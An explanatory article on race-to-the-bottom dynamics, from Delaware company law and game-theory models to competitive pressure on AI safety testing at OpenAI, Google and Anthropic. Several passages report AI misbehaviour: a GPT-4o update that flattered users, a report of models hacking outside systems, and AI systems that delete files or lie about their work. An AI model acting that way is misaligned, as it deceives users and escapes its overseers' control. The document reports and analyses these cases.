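# Race-to-the-bottom dynamics in AI development and regulation

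## Where the idea comes from: Delaware company law, regulatory competition and game theory

A race to the bottom is a competition in which each party lowers a standard to gain an advantage over its rivals, until all of them are worse off than if none had lowered it. The parties can be companies or governments. In artificial intelligence, the phrase covers two separate worries. One is that the companies building the most capable systems will cut safety work to release first, and the other is that governments will weaken their rules on AI to keep or attract the industry. Competition can also produce a race to the top, in which parties raise a standard because customers, investors, staff or regulators reward whoever keeps the higher one.

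The vocabulary comes from a quarrel over American company law that began in the 1970s and has never quite ended.

### Cary's case against Delaware

An American company chooses the state whose law governs it. A company with its offices, factories and customers in Ohio can incorporate in Delaware, and Delaware law then governs disputes between its managers and shareholders. In return, the company pays Delaware a yearly fee, the franchise tax. States can compete for this revenue through their company law. Economists call it regulatory competition when governments adjust their rules to attract or keep firms, investment or tax revenue.

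William Cary, a Columbia law professor who had chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission, argued in 1974 that states' competition for incorporations was harming shareholders. Loewenstein's *Delaware as Demon* (2000) summarizes his argument. Of the 1,505 companies on the New York Stock Exchange in January 1973, 606 had incorporated in Delaware, and incorporation brought in roughly a quarter of the state's revenue. (Newsday's *Texas going blue portends big changes in corporate power* (2026) puts such fees at 26.6% of net revenue in the year to June 2026.) A state that depends on those fees must please managers, because they decide where companies incorporate. Cary took the interests of managers and shareholders to be in conflict, so a law that pleased managers had to hurt shareholders.

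Cary's evidence was mostly legal. He reviewed a series of Delaware court decisions that he thought too favorable to management, and he noted that Delaware let companies cover their directors' legal costs more generously than New York did. He argued that if another state offered managers better terms, Delaware would match them and standards would fall further. He called this a "race for the bottom".

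A single state could not stop the decline in shareholder protection, because companies would leave for other states if it tightened its law. So Cary wanted Congress to set minimum standards that every state would have to meet. Companies would still be free to choose the state in which they incorporated.

### The replies

Ralph Winter, then a law professor and later a federal judge, answered in 1977. He accepted that states compete for fees but denied that managers could choose bad law without consequences. In Loewenstein's account of the argument, if a company incorporates in a state whose law is bad for investors, they notice and pay less for its shares. Capital then costs the company more than it costs competitors under better law, which reduces its margins and earnings. The low share price also makes the company cheap to buy, and a buyer can reincorporate it in a state whose law is better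 for shareholders and profit from the rise in value. The old managers then lose their jobs. Managers who foresee this will look for law that investors like, and states that want the fees will have to supply it.

Cary and Winter therefore disagree about a factual question, whether the harm from bad law comes back to the manager who chose it. Roberta Romano, a Yale law professor, tested this with an event study, which compares a company's share price when it announces a move to another state with the price that a statistical model predicts for a day without the announcement. If Cary were right, the price should fall. Romano (2014), in *The Market for Corporate Law Redux*, reviewed eight such studies, including an early one of her own, and all eight found gains. The gains averaged 1.28%, which is large for a corporate announcement, though in two of the studies the result was only marginally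 significant.

These figures may partly reflect investors' approval of new business plans, which companies often announce along with the move. Romano sorted the moves by type of plan and found no significant difference, which makes that explanation less likely. A more basic limit is that a gain on moving to Delaware shows that investors prefer its law to the law the company left, but not whether competition among states produces better law than Cary's national minimum would, since no company has ever had such a minimum to move to. Evidence from company valuations has also weakened. Robert Daines found in 2001 that Delaware companies were worth about 5% more than others, relative to the cost of replacing their assets. Guhan Subramanian, using later years, found a difference of 2.8%, and no significant difference in the most recent of them.

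Lucian Bebchuk of Harvard took a middle position in *Federalism and the Corporation* (1992), arguing that competition between states might work tolerably for most of company law but still fail on particular matters. SMU Cox Corporate Governance Initiative's *Corporate Law History* (2026) summarises the two kinds of failure he identified, in which managers exploit their position or people outside the bargain bear costs. He wanted targeted federal rules for both.

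Takeovers became the standard example. Winter's mechanism relies on hostile buyers throwing out bad managers, so a law that blocks those buyers disables it. In *Federalism and Takeover Law*, Bebchuk and Ferrell argued that states have an incentive to over-protect managers from takeovers, and had done so. Romano concedes much of this. More than forty states passed laws against takeovers, often at the request of a local company that was a target or expected to become one. But Delaware acted late and passed a mild law. When Pennsylvania adopted a severe version, share prices fell, investors protested and most of the state's public companies opted out. Romano also doubts that Congress would have done better, since its own takeover bills also tended to protect managers.

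All this assumes that states compete, but two papers from 2002 found that Delaware had hardly any competitors. In *The Myth of State Competition in Corporate Law*, Kahan and Kamar (2002) calculated what other states stood to earn. Nevada, reputedly Delaware's leading rival, was making about $26,200 a year from the public companies it had drawn from elsewhere, too little to motivate a state to rewrite its legal code. In *Vigorous Race or Leisurely Walk*, Bebchuk and Hamdani (2002) counted the companies that incorporate outside their home state and found that Delaware takes about 85% of them. It had 216 such companies from the Fortune 500, while every other state had fewer than ten. They attributed the lack of rivals to Delaware's specialised court and the advantages of using the same law as everybody else. A challenger would need years to build anything similar, and Delaware could copy any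 improvement in the meantime.

Romano replied that states compete defensively, to keep their local firms rather than to unseat Delaware. After a Delaware court decision in 1985 frightened company directors, 35 states reduced directors' exposure to lawsuits by 1987. In several of them, according to the legislative record, the purpose was to stop companies leaving for Delaware. The two sets of facts seem compatible to me, since a state can keep its own companies without taking much business from Delaware. Nevada has since become a more serious case. It raised its fees, and in the 2000s it rewrote its law to shield managers more than Delaware does. Michal Barzuza, who documented the change, thinks a real race for the bottom would follow if other states copied it. Larry Ribstein took the kinder view that some firms, especially small ones, are paying for protection from pointless lawsuits.

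Roe (2003), in *Delaware's Competition*, argued that Delaware's main rival is the federal government, not other states. When an issue in company law is big enough, Congress takes it over, as it did in 2002 after the accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom, or Delaware's lawmakers act knowing that it might. We therefore observe only state law that the federal government has tolerated. The federal threat may be the reason that law is good, and where it is bad, the states might have done better or worse on their own. Roe concluded that the evidence cannot settle whether competition between states produces a race to the top or to the bottom.

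Tesla and other companies have left Delaware since a judge there struck down Elon Musk's pay package at Tesla in January 2024. The SMU Cox Corporate Governance Initiative found an average share-price change of −0.22% across 47 announced moves, indistinguishable from zero, which fits the view that investors care little about the choice of state. Delaware responded in 2025 by easing court review of deals with controlling shareholders, much as Cary would have predicted. The effect on shareholders is disputed. *The Price of Delaware Corporate Law Reform* (Khoo and Tallarita, 2025) found that Delaware firms fell about 1.4% against their peers, while *Did SB21's Changes to Delaware Corporate Law Harm Shareholders?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2025) reported no discernible effect on S&P 500 companies.

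### Pollution, labour and trade

Company law is an easy case in one respect, because the shareholders hurt by a bad rule can pay less for the shares. People who live downwind of a factory can't offset the harm in this way. Economists call a cost or benefit that falls on someone other than the person who causes it an externality, and Romano herself notes that states will do too much of anything whose costs they can make fall on non-residents.

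Richard Revesz nevertheless applied Winter's argument to environmental regulation in a 1992 article, *Rehabilitating Interstate Competition*. A state that wants a factory weighs the jobs and taxes against dirtier air for its own residents. One state may reasonably accept a trade that another refuses, so standards vary between states without a race to the bottom. Revesz added that a federal minimum standard for pollution would not end the competition, because states could still offer lower taxes or weaker workplace rules. He made an exception for pollution that crosses state lines, because it harms people outside the state that granted the permit.

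Economists took a while to establish whether polluting industry moves to places with lax rules. Adam Jaffe and colleagues reviewed the American evidence in 1995 and found little sign of large effects, partly because pollution control was a small share of most manufacturers' costs. Later work with better methods did find movement. Michael Greenstone (2002) found that American counties under strict air-quality rules lost jobs and investment in polluting industries relative to counties under looser rules. Arik Levinson and Scott Taylor (2008) found that American imports from Canada and Mexico rose most in the industries whose pollution-control costs had risen most.

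But a race to the bottom also requires governments to lower their standards in response to factories moving, and there is less evidence of this. David Wheeler of the World Bank pointed out in 2001 that the air in large cities of China, Brazil and Mexico had been getting cleaner during years of heavy foreign investment.

The evidence for a race to the bottom is stronger for labour rules. Ronald Davies and Krishna Vadlamannati (2013) studied labour standards in more than a hundred countries from 1985 to 2002 and found that when standards fell in some countries, they tended to fall in others. The link was stronger for enforcement than for written laws, plausibly because a government can stop sending inspectors without a vote in parliament. But trade can also raise standards. Brian Greenhill, Layna Mosley and Aseem Prakash (2009) found that developing countries tended to have stronger labour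 laws when they exported to countries with strong labour laws, though the effect on actual practice was weaker.

David Vogel's *Trading Up* (1995) named the two directions in which standards can move. The Delaware effect is the claimed lowering of standards when jurisdictions compete for firms. The California effect is the raising of standards, and Vogel based it on car emissions rules. US law lets California set stricter limits than the national ones and lets other states adopt California's. Carmakers that want to sell in that large market have to build cleaner cars. Once they do, they lose little, and may gain on their rivals, if other places demand the same. The Brussels effect, the spread of EU rules beyond the EU, is a later, related idea. The California effect depends on what the rule covers. California can ban the sale of high-emission cars wherever they are made, but its rules on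 how factories treat workers or handle waste don't bind factories abroad.

### Why both firms hurry

Game theory reduces the problem to two players, such as two firms developing the same product, each of which can be careful or hasty. If both are careful, each gets 3. If both are hasty, each gets 1. If only one is hasty, it reaches the market first and gets 5, while its careful rival gets 0. Each cell of the table lists Firm A's number first and Firm B's second.

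| | B is careful | B is hasty |
|---|---|---|
| A is careful | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| A is hasty | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B is careful, A gets 3 from care and 5 from haste. If B is hasty, A gets 0 from care and 1 from haste. A therefore does better with haste whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both end up hasty with 1 each, though both would prefer the 3 they would each get if both were careful. This outcome is a Nash equilibrium because neither can do better by changing only its own choice. A game in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, though both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection, is a prisoner's dilemma. This game also involves an externality, since a firm that turns hasty against a careful rival gains 2 and lowers the rival's payoff by 3.

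The game changes if the payoff for haste against a careful rival falls from 5 to 2, perhaps because customers distrust a rushed product or because investors mark the firm down, as Winter expected. Care against a careful rival brings 3, so it is now better than haste. Against a hasty rival, haste is still better, by 1 to 0. The game has become a stag hunt, in which each firm's best reply is to match the other's choice. It has two stable outcomes, both careful or both hasty, and which one results depends on how far the firms trust each other. If A puts the chance that B will be careful at *p*, care is worth 3*p* to A and haste is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*. Care is the better bet only when *p* is above one half, so two firms that would both rather be careful can still rush if each doubts that the other will be careful.

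The two games call for different remedies. In a stag hunt, credible information about what the rival is doing may be enough to keep both firms careful. In a prisoner's dilemma, that information doesn't help unless something also changes the payoffs. A fine of more than 2 on any hasty firm would change them enough, and Cary's federal floor works on the same principle. Repeated play can also keep firms careful. Suppose each firm stays careful until the other is hasty, and is then hasty for good. A firm that turns hasty first gets 5 once and 1 in every later round, instead of 3 in every round. It does at least as well by staying careful if it values each round at least half as much as the one before it. Repetition helps little if a single win would end the contest, because there would be no later rounds in which to punish haste.

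Economists have studied contests of that kind as patent races. In Glenn Loury's 1979 model, identical firms decide how much to spend on research, more spending brings the discovery sooner on average, and the first to finish takes the whole prize. A firm that spends more improves its chances partly by reducing everyone else's. Because it ignores that loss, each firm spends more than is best for the group. This result assumes that the prize is worth as much to the winner as the invention is to society. Where outsiders gain far more than the inventor can charge for, firms may spend too little. The race in Loury's model wastes money but doesn't affect safety. If care takes time, though, a prize for finishing first means that a firm gives up more by being careful, which raises the 5 in the table.

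### Four conditions

For a competition to become a race to the bottom, four things have to hold:

- A lower standard wins an advantage. The saving in money or time has to be large enough to matter, and for most manufacturers the cost of pollution control was not.
- The prize can move to whoever lowers the standard. A company can change its state of incorporation with a board proposal and a shareholder vote, while a mine stays where the ore is.
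- Much of the cost falls on others. Shareholders can protect themselves through the price they pay, and neighbours of a factory cannot.
- The parties cannot bind one another. No enforceable agreement, prospect of future dealings or higher authority holds the standard in place, as Congress may have done for Delaware.

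## How the idea was applied to AI: models and arguments, 2013 to 2026

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) simplifies the race to build powerful AI to a game in which each team moves once. It began as a technical report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and appeared in a journal in 2016. Later papers that model AI races routinely cite it.

### A race with one move

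The game has *n* teams. Each team has a random capability *c*, with every value from 0 to μ equally likely. The team then picks a level of safety *s*, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for full precautions. Precautions take time, so a team's score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds the AI. That AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. The larger μ is, the more capability matters relative to skimping on safety. If μ is 10, the most capable team will usually win whatever the others do about safety. If μ is 0.5, any team can win by dropping its precautions while the others keep theirs.

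A team gets 1 if it builds a working AI, 1 − *e* if a rival does, and 0 if anyone causes a disaster. The *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose first that nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. All teams then choose the same *s*, and each wins with probability 1/*n*. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning is worth *s* to it and losing to an equally careful rival is worth *s*(1 − *e*), so the difference is *se* and the expected gain is ε*se*/μ. Against this, the team would have won anyway with probability 1/*n*, and in that case it has added ε to the risk of disaster, an expected loss of ε/*n*. The gain and the loss are equal when

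*s* = μ/(*en*).

That is the Nash equilibrium whenever μ is below *en*. Above that, every team takes full precautions. Below it, teams stop short of cutting precautions to zero because a win is worth less when it will probably end in disaster. With more teams, each one cuts further because it was less likely to win anyway and so has less to lose.

A team that knows only its own capability *c* chooses a safety level of *s* = *c*/(*en* − *e* + 1), or full safety if the formula gives more than 1. Less capable teams therefore take more risk. For μ up to *en* − *e* + 1, the overall risk of disaster is 1 − *n*μ/((*n* + 1)(*en* − *e* + 1)).

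If everyone knows everyone's capability, only the gap Δ between the best team and the second matters. When the leader's safety is *s*, the runner-up can overtake only by going below *s* − Δ. Overtaking is worth at most *s* − Δ to the runner-up, and losing is worth *s*(1 − *e*), so the leader has to keep its own safety at or below Δ/*e* to make overtaking pointless. The risk is 1 − μ/(*e*(*n* + 1)) when μ is below *e*. When μ is above *e*, the risk is higher than this formula gives by (μ − *e*)ⁿ⁺¹/(*e*(*n* + 1)μⁿ).

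With μ = 1.5, the probabilities of disaster are:

| | No information | Private information | Public information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, *e* = 1 | 25% | 50% | 52% |
| Five teams, *e* = 1 | 70% | 75% | 75% |
| Two teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 33% | 30% |

In every row, the risk is lowest when teams don't know where they stand. Such a team might be ahead, so it has reason to be cautious. A team that knows it is weak has little to lose by taking risks, and a leader that knows a rival is close must cut precautions to stay in front. Extra teams usually add danger, but with private information, *e* = 0.5 and μ = 5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3% to about 1%. This is because only weak teams cut precautions, and a weak team wins only if all the others are weaker.

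The alarming figures in the first two rows assume that each team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. That might be true of countries at war, but it is a strong assumption to make about companies. The model also leaves out time, so teams can't learn how dangerous the technology is, respond when a rival cuts corners, or stay careful for as long as the others do. Armstrong and colleagues themselves suggested adding levels of enmity that differ between teams, less precise information and a gradual process.

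### Moloch and multipolar traps

In *Meditations on Moloch*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2014) made a much broader argument, without equations. He named the problem after a god to whom, in legend, people sacrificed their children. In a multipolar trap, many competitors can each gain an advantage by giving up something they value, and any who refuse are outcompeted. In the end everyone's relative position is about the same as before, but the thing they valued is gone.

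One of his examples is a prisoner's dilemma with a thousand players, each running a fish farm on the same lake. Each farm would earn $1,000 a month in clean water, but each farm's waste costs every farm $1 a month, so without filters none makes a profit. A filter costs $300 a month to run. If every farm runs one, each earns $700. A farmer who switches his off saves $300 and loses $1 to his own waste, so he earns $999 while the others earn $699. Others copy him. Once 400 have switched off, they earn $600 each, less than when everyone filtered, and the farmers who still filter earn $300. A voluntary pact doesn't help much, because a farmer earns the most by staying out while all the others join.

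Alexander thought four things restrain such traps. Physical limits stop some sacrifices, since workers have to sleep. Spare resources let competitors pursue things that don't help them win. Competition for customers or voters often rewards giving people what they want. And people can coordinate, above all through governments. He expected technology to weaken these restraints. Nintil's *Slaying Alexander's Moloch* objects that he assumes wholly selfish people, and that 95% selfishness would leave room for cooperation. That wouldn't be enough in the lake example, where a farmer who gave his neighbours' losses 5% of the weight of his own would count only $51 of harm against the $300 saved.

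The former poker player Liv Boeree has since used "Moloch" on the podcast Clearer Thinking to mean badly aligned incentives in general, with arms races as the standard example. The writer Daniel Schmachtenberger has used "multipolar traps" in the same way.

### What makes cooperation possible

Most competitive industries don't race to the bottom on safety. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, all then at OpenAI, used drug companies as an example. These companies also gain from being early to market, but regulation, liability and customers make them pay for much of the harm they cause. Askell and her colleagues thought these pressures were weaker in AI because buyers can't judge how safe a complex model is, much of the harm falls on third parties, and few laws then dealt with AI specifically.

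They named five factors that make cooperation more likely, where cooperating means keeping up an acceptable investment in safety and not giving up competition altogether. Each factor corresponds to something in the earlier game between a careful and a hasty firm:

| Factor | What it changes in the game |
|---|---|
| Shared Upside | Raises the 3 that each firm gets when both are careful |
| Low Advantage | Lowers the 5 for haste against a careful rival |
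| Low Exposure | Raises the 0 for care against a hasty rival |
| Shared Downside | Lowers the 1 that each firm gets when both are hasty |
| High Trust | Raises *p*, the chance each firm gives to the other being careful |

The factors also work together. In the stag hunt version of the game, where the 5 has fallen to 2, care is the better choice only when *p* is above one half. If a careful firm with a careless rival also gets 0.5 instead of 0, the threshold drops to one third.

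Askell and colleagues presented this as an analysis of pessimistic cases. They acknowledged that late entrants to a market often do better than pioneers, because they can copy the pioneers' research and wait for the rules to settle. They also thought AI development might have no finish line, which would let companies reward and punish one another over time.

### More rivals, more danger?

Economists produced several new models in 2026. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of mental work. Each firm divides scarce resources between speed and safety. When the same total resources are divided among more firms, a larger share goes into speed, and AGI is more likely to end in catastrophe when it arrives.

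When the number of firms exceeds a critical level, they race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. Dziuda explained why in a 2026 article from UChicago Harris, the public policy school where she works. A catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it raced, so it may as well race and hope to win. This could explain why some heads of AI companies warn of disaster and ask for regulation while spending billions on development. But their behavior doesn't prove that they face this situation, since a firm that expected to profit from regulation might ask for it too. Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but whether it makes catastrophe more or less likely depends on which side of the critical number the industry is on.

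An earlier model by one of the same economists gives the opposite result. In Polborn (2025), *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, each player chooses how loosely to restrain its technology. Looser restraint makes the technology stronger in the contest, and the loosest choice anyone makes sets the risk for all. Being stricter than the loosest player would therefore reduce a player's chance of winning without making anyone safer, so all end up equally loose, at a level that depends only on the most reckless player. The risk is highest with two players, provided the prize is small compared with the catastrophe. With more players, loosening restraint slightly is less likely to decide who wins. The benefit of doing so is proportional to (*N* − 1)/*N*², where *N* is the number of players, which is 0.25 for two players and 0.16 for five.

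The two results differ because extra firms shift resources from safety to speed in the 2026 model, but reduce the reward for taking additional risk in Polborn's. Anyone who wants to merge AI companies to improve safety, or to break them up, would need to know which effect is larger, and no one has measured that.

### Whether a shared disaster restrains the racers

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argued that the threat of a disaster large enough to ruin every competitor need not make them slow down. If a rival is going to deploy anyway, a disaster harms a firm equally whether it deployed or waited. In the earlier payoff table, this subtracts 10 from both of a firm's payoffs against a hasty rival, leaving −10 for care and −9 for haste, so haste is still better. In Tan's model, a larger disaster even widens the range of conditions in which both sides deploy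 at an expected loss. Tan's remedies are to make whoever deploys liable for the harm or to share the winner's prize.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, reached a more hopeful result by giving the firms time to respond to each other. In their model, two firms continuously choose how fast to develop AI, from a standstill to full speed. Safety research advances at a fixed pace, slower than full-speed development. Whenever the leading firm's AI is ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. The leader can therefore lower the risk by pausing, whereas a firm in Tan's model can't lower it by waiting.

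The outcome depends on the hazard, the rate at which disaster strikes. If it is low, the firms only race. If it is high, racing is no longer an equilibrium, and they keep close to the pace of safety research. In between, either can happen, as in a stag hunt. For example, if racing raises both firms' profits by 20% a year and safety advances at half the racing speed, keeping to the pace of safety raises profits by 10% a year. Both firms then gain from keeping to that pace once racing carries an effective risk of disaster above 10% a year. Below that level they are better off racing, and any victims are outside the industry. Because the model omits the public's losses, conduct that it treats as safe enough for the firms can still be much too dangerous for everyone else.

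Secrecy makes restraint harder in Fudenberg and Koh's model. If a company's internal systems become visible only when it deploys them, it can build a lead before its rival notices, and a longer delay makes this more tempting. Information added danger in the 2013 model because teams moved only once, so they could use what they learned about how strong they were only to decide how much safety to give up. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can see whether a rival has kept to the slower pace and speed up if it hasn't. Openness about capabilities should therefore help while firms still have time to respond, but could do harm in a final sprint.

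### Putting numbers on the race

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, estimated how much a common rule would slow three competing labs. The model covers a "takeoff", from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab divides its computing power between customers, safety research and capability research. In the model, racing labs complete the takeoff in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. If a rule sets the same research share for all three labs, chosen to maximise their joint payoff, the takeoff lasts 69 months and the chance of catastrophe falls to about 4%.

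Gan took two assumptions, the 18 months and the 75%, from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also set the strength of the contest so that racing labs would put half their computing power into capability research. The model therefore can't show that labs will race this fast, only what would have to drive them if they did. At racing speed, one more month of delay would lower the cumulative hazard by 0.083. A lab motivated only by impatience and its own share of the danger would accept the delay for less than a tenth of that reduction, so most of the pressure must come from the prize for arriving first.

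The common rule is also more drastic than it may seem from the 69-month figure. Computing power keeps growing during the takeoff, so halving the research share delays the end only from 18 months to 22. Gan's formula gives 69 months only if the research share is below 0.1 percent, which is close to halting research.

A lab that adopts the rule alone achieves much less, because its rivals slow down only partly. Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors also found that rivals slow down when a firm credibly commits to caution, so the two models differ mainly in how much weight they give that response. In Gan's model, the White House accord on superintelligence, which six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026, doesn't slow the race at all. It provides for safety controls and audits but doesn't limit speed, so each lab still gains as much from going faster. The audits could still reduce the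 danger by increasing safety work, but making every lab devote a quarter of its computing power to safety lowers the risk of catastrophe only from 75% to about 54%.

### Waiting too long

Competition can also make companies release products too slowly. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models two firms that can each release an AI product now, or test it privately and decide later. A release shows whether the product is safe, and because the firms use similar technology, the rival also learns something about its own product. Each firm may therefore wait for the other to take the risk, even when both would profit more if they released now.

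As the probability that the technology is unsafe rises, the firms go from releasing too early to waiting too long. When the probability is higher still, neither releases, which is also what they would choose if they decided together. A larger reward for being first makes early release more likely. So does greater similarity between the products, because a head start is worth most when the rival's product also turns out to be safe and can compete. The model assumes that a firm can withdraw an unsafe product and prevent further harm. Without that assumption, learning from a release would be much less attractive.

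### How people play the race

These results all follow from assumed payoffs. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, July 2026) analysed the choices of 338 people, recruited online, who raced in pairs as rival companies. In each round, each player chose either safe development, which moved them one step forward, or unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more immediately. A race lasted nine rounds on average, and the player in front at the end won 100 units. But the winner could lose everything, with a probability that rose with their share of unsafe choices, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group.

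The payoffs create a trap at the two higher settings, 60% and 90%. Two players who are always safe end an average race with 59 units each. Two who are always unsafe can expect about 61 each at the 10% setting, but only 27 at 60% and 7 at 90%. Participants often chose unsafe development even at 90%, and did so no less than at 60%. The researchers had predicted that these two groups would differ and that people's general appetite for risk would matter, but neither prediction held.

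The researchers then looked for other patterns, so these findings are exploratory and still need to be confirmed. Participants copied their rivals. When a participant was level and had just played safe, the odds of an unsafe choice were about 1.8 times as high if the rival had just played unsafe. Falling behind also mattered, but the evidence for this is weaker than the paper's title suggests. After a round in which both players had been safe, each step behind raised the odds of an unsafe choice by about a third. That estimate was barely statistically significant, and it was not significant when the researchers left out what participants had done in the first round. Players in the experiment also bore only their own risk, so one player's unsafe choices could not cause a disaster for the other.

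That August, *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) repeated the race with seven language models and up to five players. It found no common strategy, and models that could recite the rules sometimes lost track of the state of the game.

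## AI companies under competitive pressure, 2018 to 2026

OpenAI, then a nonprofit laboratory, wrote in its 2018 Charter that it feared late-stage AGI development "becoming a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions". It promised to stop competing with, and start assisting, any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI before it did. The details would depend on the case, but a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". In the terms of the 2013 race model, a company that sincerely makes this promise has almost no enmity towards a careful rival, and so has little reason to cut precautions to beat it.

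The promise would have been hard to apply. OpenAI would have had to estimate a competitor's chances of success when the competitor's best work was secret, and decide whether the two shared the same values. Nobody else had a say in either judgment or could enforce the result. The same Charter also committed OpenAI to staying at the cutting edge, so by the time a rival's chances were clearly better than even, OpenAI would probably have thought its own chances were better than even too.

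*Our principles* (Altman, 2026), published in April 2026, set out five principles for OpenAI but left out the Charter's promise to step aside for a safer project. The closest it comes is Altman's expectation that OpenAI will sometimes need to work with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before going further. Desmarais, in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here’s what’s changing*, concluded that the promise no longer holds. But the Charter was still on OpenAI's website in August 2026, so the two documents don't match. Altman promised to be open about when, how and why OpenAI's principles change, yet he gave no reason for this omission.

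### The race after ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and two much larger companies soon responded. Google had been testing a similar chatbot, LaMDA, but had not released it to the general public, partly because it feared that the chatbot's errors would damage its reputation. On 6 February 2023 Google announced a public chatbot, Bard. The next day Microsoft, OpenAI's main investor, presented a version of its Bing search engine that ran on an OpenAI model. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said, "A race starts today."

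In *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), Dan Hendrycks, Mantas Mazeika and Thomas Woodside of the Center for AI Safety wrote that competition puts immediate pressure on managers to cut safety work. Over a longer period, they expected companies that hand more work and decisions to AI to cut their costs and grow, while those that keep people in charge shrink. Human control could then decline gradually without anyone having chosen to give it up.

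The Boeing 737 Max has been cited as a precedent for a race to the bottom in AI. Boeing wanted a more fuel-efficient airliner quickly because Airbus was already selling one. It added software to correct the plane's handling, but tested it poorly and didn't train pilots properly to deal with it. Two crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people.

The Boeing case shows that pressure from a single rival can damage safety even at an experienced company in a closely regulated industry. It is weaker evidence of a race to the bottom, because Airbus competed for the same orders without a comparable disaster. Boeing also bore much of the cost, as Winter would have expected. Regulators grounded the plane for well over a year, and the company lost billions of dollars. But that correction came only after two crashes, and a similar one would not help after an AI disaster from which nobody could recover.

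### Did companies cut corners, and was a rival the reason?

In July 2024 *The Washington Post* reported that OpenAI had squeezed safety tests of GPT-4o into a single week. Members of the safety team said they felt pressured to meet a May launch date that managers had already set. The company had invited staff to a launch party before the tests began. OpenAI said it had not cut corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful. *The Wall Street Journal* later reported that executives had wanted to launch before Google's annual developer conference, which opened the day after OpenAI presented the model. This report is unusually direct evidence of a rival's influence, although it relies on unnamed insiders.

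The *Financial Times* reported in April 2025 that OpenAI was giving staff and outside testers only days to examine new models, compared with six months for GPT-4, which came out in 2023. The newspaper's sources blamed competitive pressure, while OpenAI said it had made testing more efficient, partly through automation. Both explanations could be true. Automated tests can quickly do work that used to take weeks, but they check for dangers that somebody has already thought of. One person who worked on GPT-4 told the newspaper that some of its dangerous capabilities were discovered only two months into testing.

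Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 without a model card, the document in which a developer describes a model's tests and known limits. Google told TechCrunch that the release was experimental, that it had tested the model for safety and that the card would follow. It published one about three weeks after the release. Google was releasing models faster than before, which is consistent with competitive pressure, but nobody showed that a rival caused the delay. A late report is less serious than a missing test, but outsiders can't tell which has happened until the report appears.

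In April 2025, OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework, the policy that governs its work on severe risks, to say that it may adjust its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It must first confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment and judge that it won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promises to keep its safeguards at a more protective level. The clause sets a rule for future decisions and doesn't itself relax any requirement. But it describes how one company's low standard could spread to another, and OpenAI itself decides whether the conditions are met.

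According to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026), *The New York Times* reported in September 2026 that OpenAI executives had disregarded internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. Executives may ignore warnings because they are in a hurry or because they think the warnings are wrong, so the report is better evidence of poor safety management than of a race.

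### Anthropic's race to the top

Dario Amodei and other former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021. They hoped to show that a careful company could succeed commercially and to make its competitors more careful too. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says that when recruits choose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. Once a few have done this, he writes, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He doesn't name any practices or companies, so this is hard to check. He also acknowledges that Anthropic can do more to improve other companies' practices when it leads the industry, but that leading also speeds the industry up.

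The spread of safety policies is better evidence. In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which consisted of if-then commitments. If a model became capable of, say, helping people make biological weapons, Anthropic would have to introduce stricter safeguards. Anthropic (2026) credits the policy with encouraging OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt broadly similar ones, which they did in December 2023 and May 2024 respectively. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, count eleven other companies that have since adopted such frameworks.

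Competition and government requests both led AI companies to publish safety policies. Anthropic had provided an example for others to copy, but the British government also asked leading companies to publish their policies before its AI summit in November 2023, and sixteen companies promised at the Seoul summit in May 2024 to publish frameworks.

The policy seems to have made a practical difference inside Anthropic. To meet its own standard, the company developed filters that block dangerous questions and answers about chemical and biological weapons, and it began using the full set of safeguards in May 2025. Some other companies now use similar filters.

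Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute is more broadly optimistic, arguing that competition rewards better alignment, which means getting a model to do what people intend. The argument has some merit. OpenAI found in 2022 that people preferred the answers of a small model trained on human feedback to those of a model more than a hundred times larger without that training. A business that lets an AI system work on its files also has good reason to pay for one that won't delete them or lie about what it has done.

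Customers reward only what they notice and care about. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that flattered users and endorsed their bad ideas. Users had liked it in trials, and OpenAI had released it even though some of its expert testers thought the model's behavior felt off. Customers have even less reason to reward safeguards against weapons-making, which protect strangers and make the product worse for a biologist whose legitimate question triggers the filter.

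### The promise to pause

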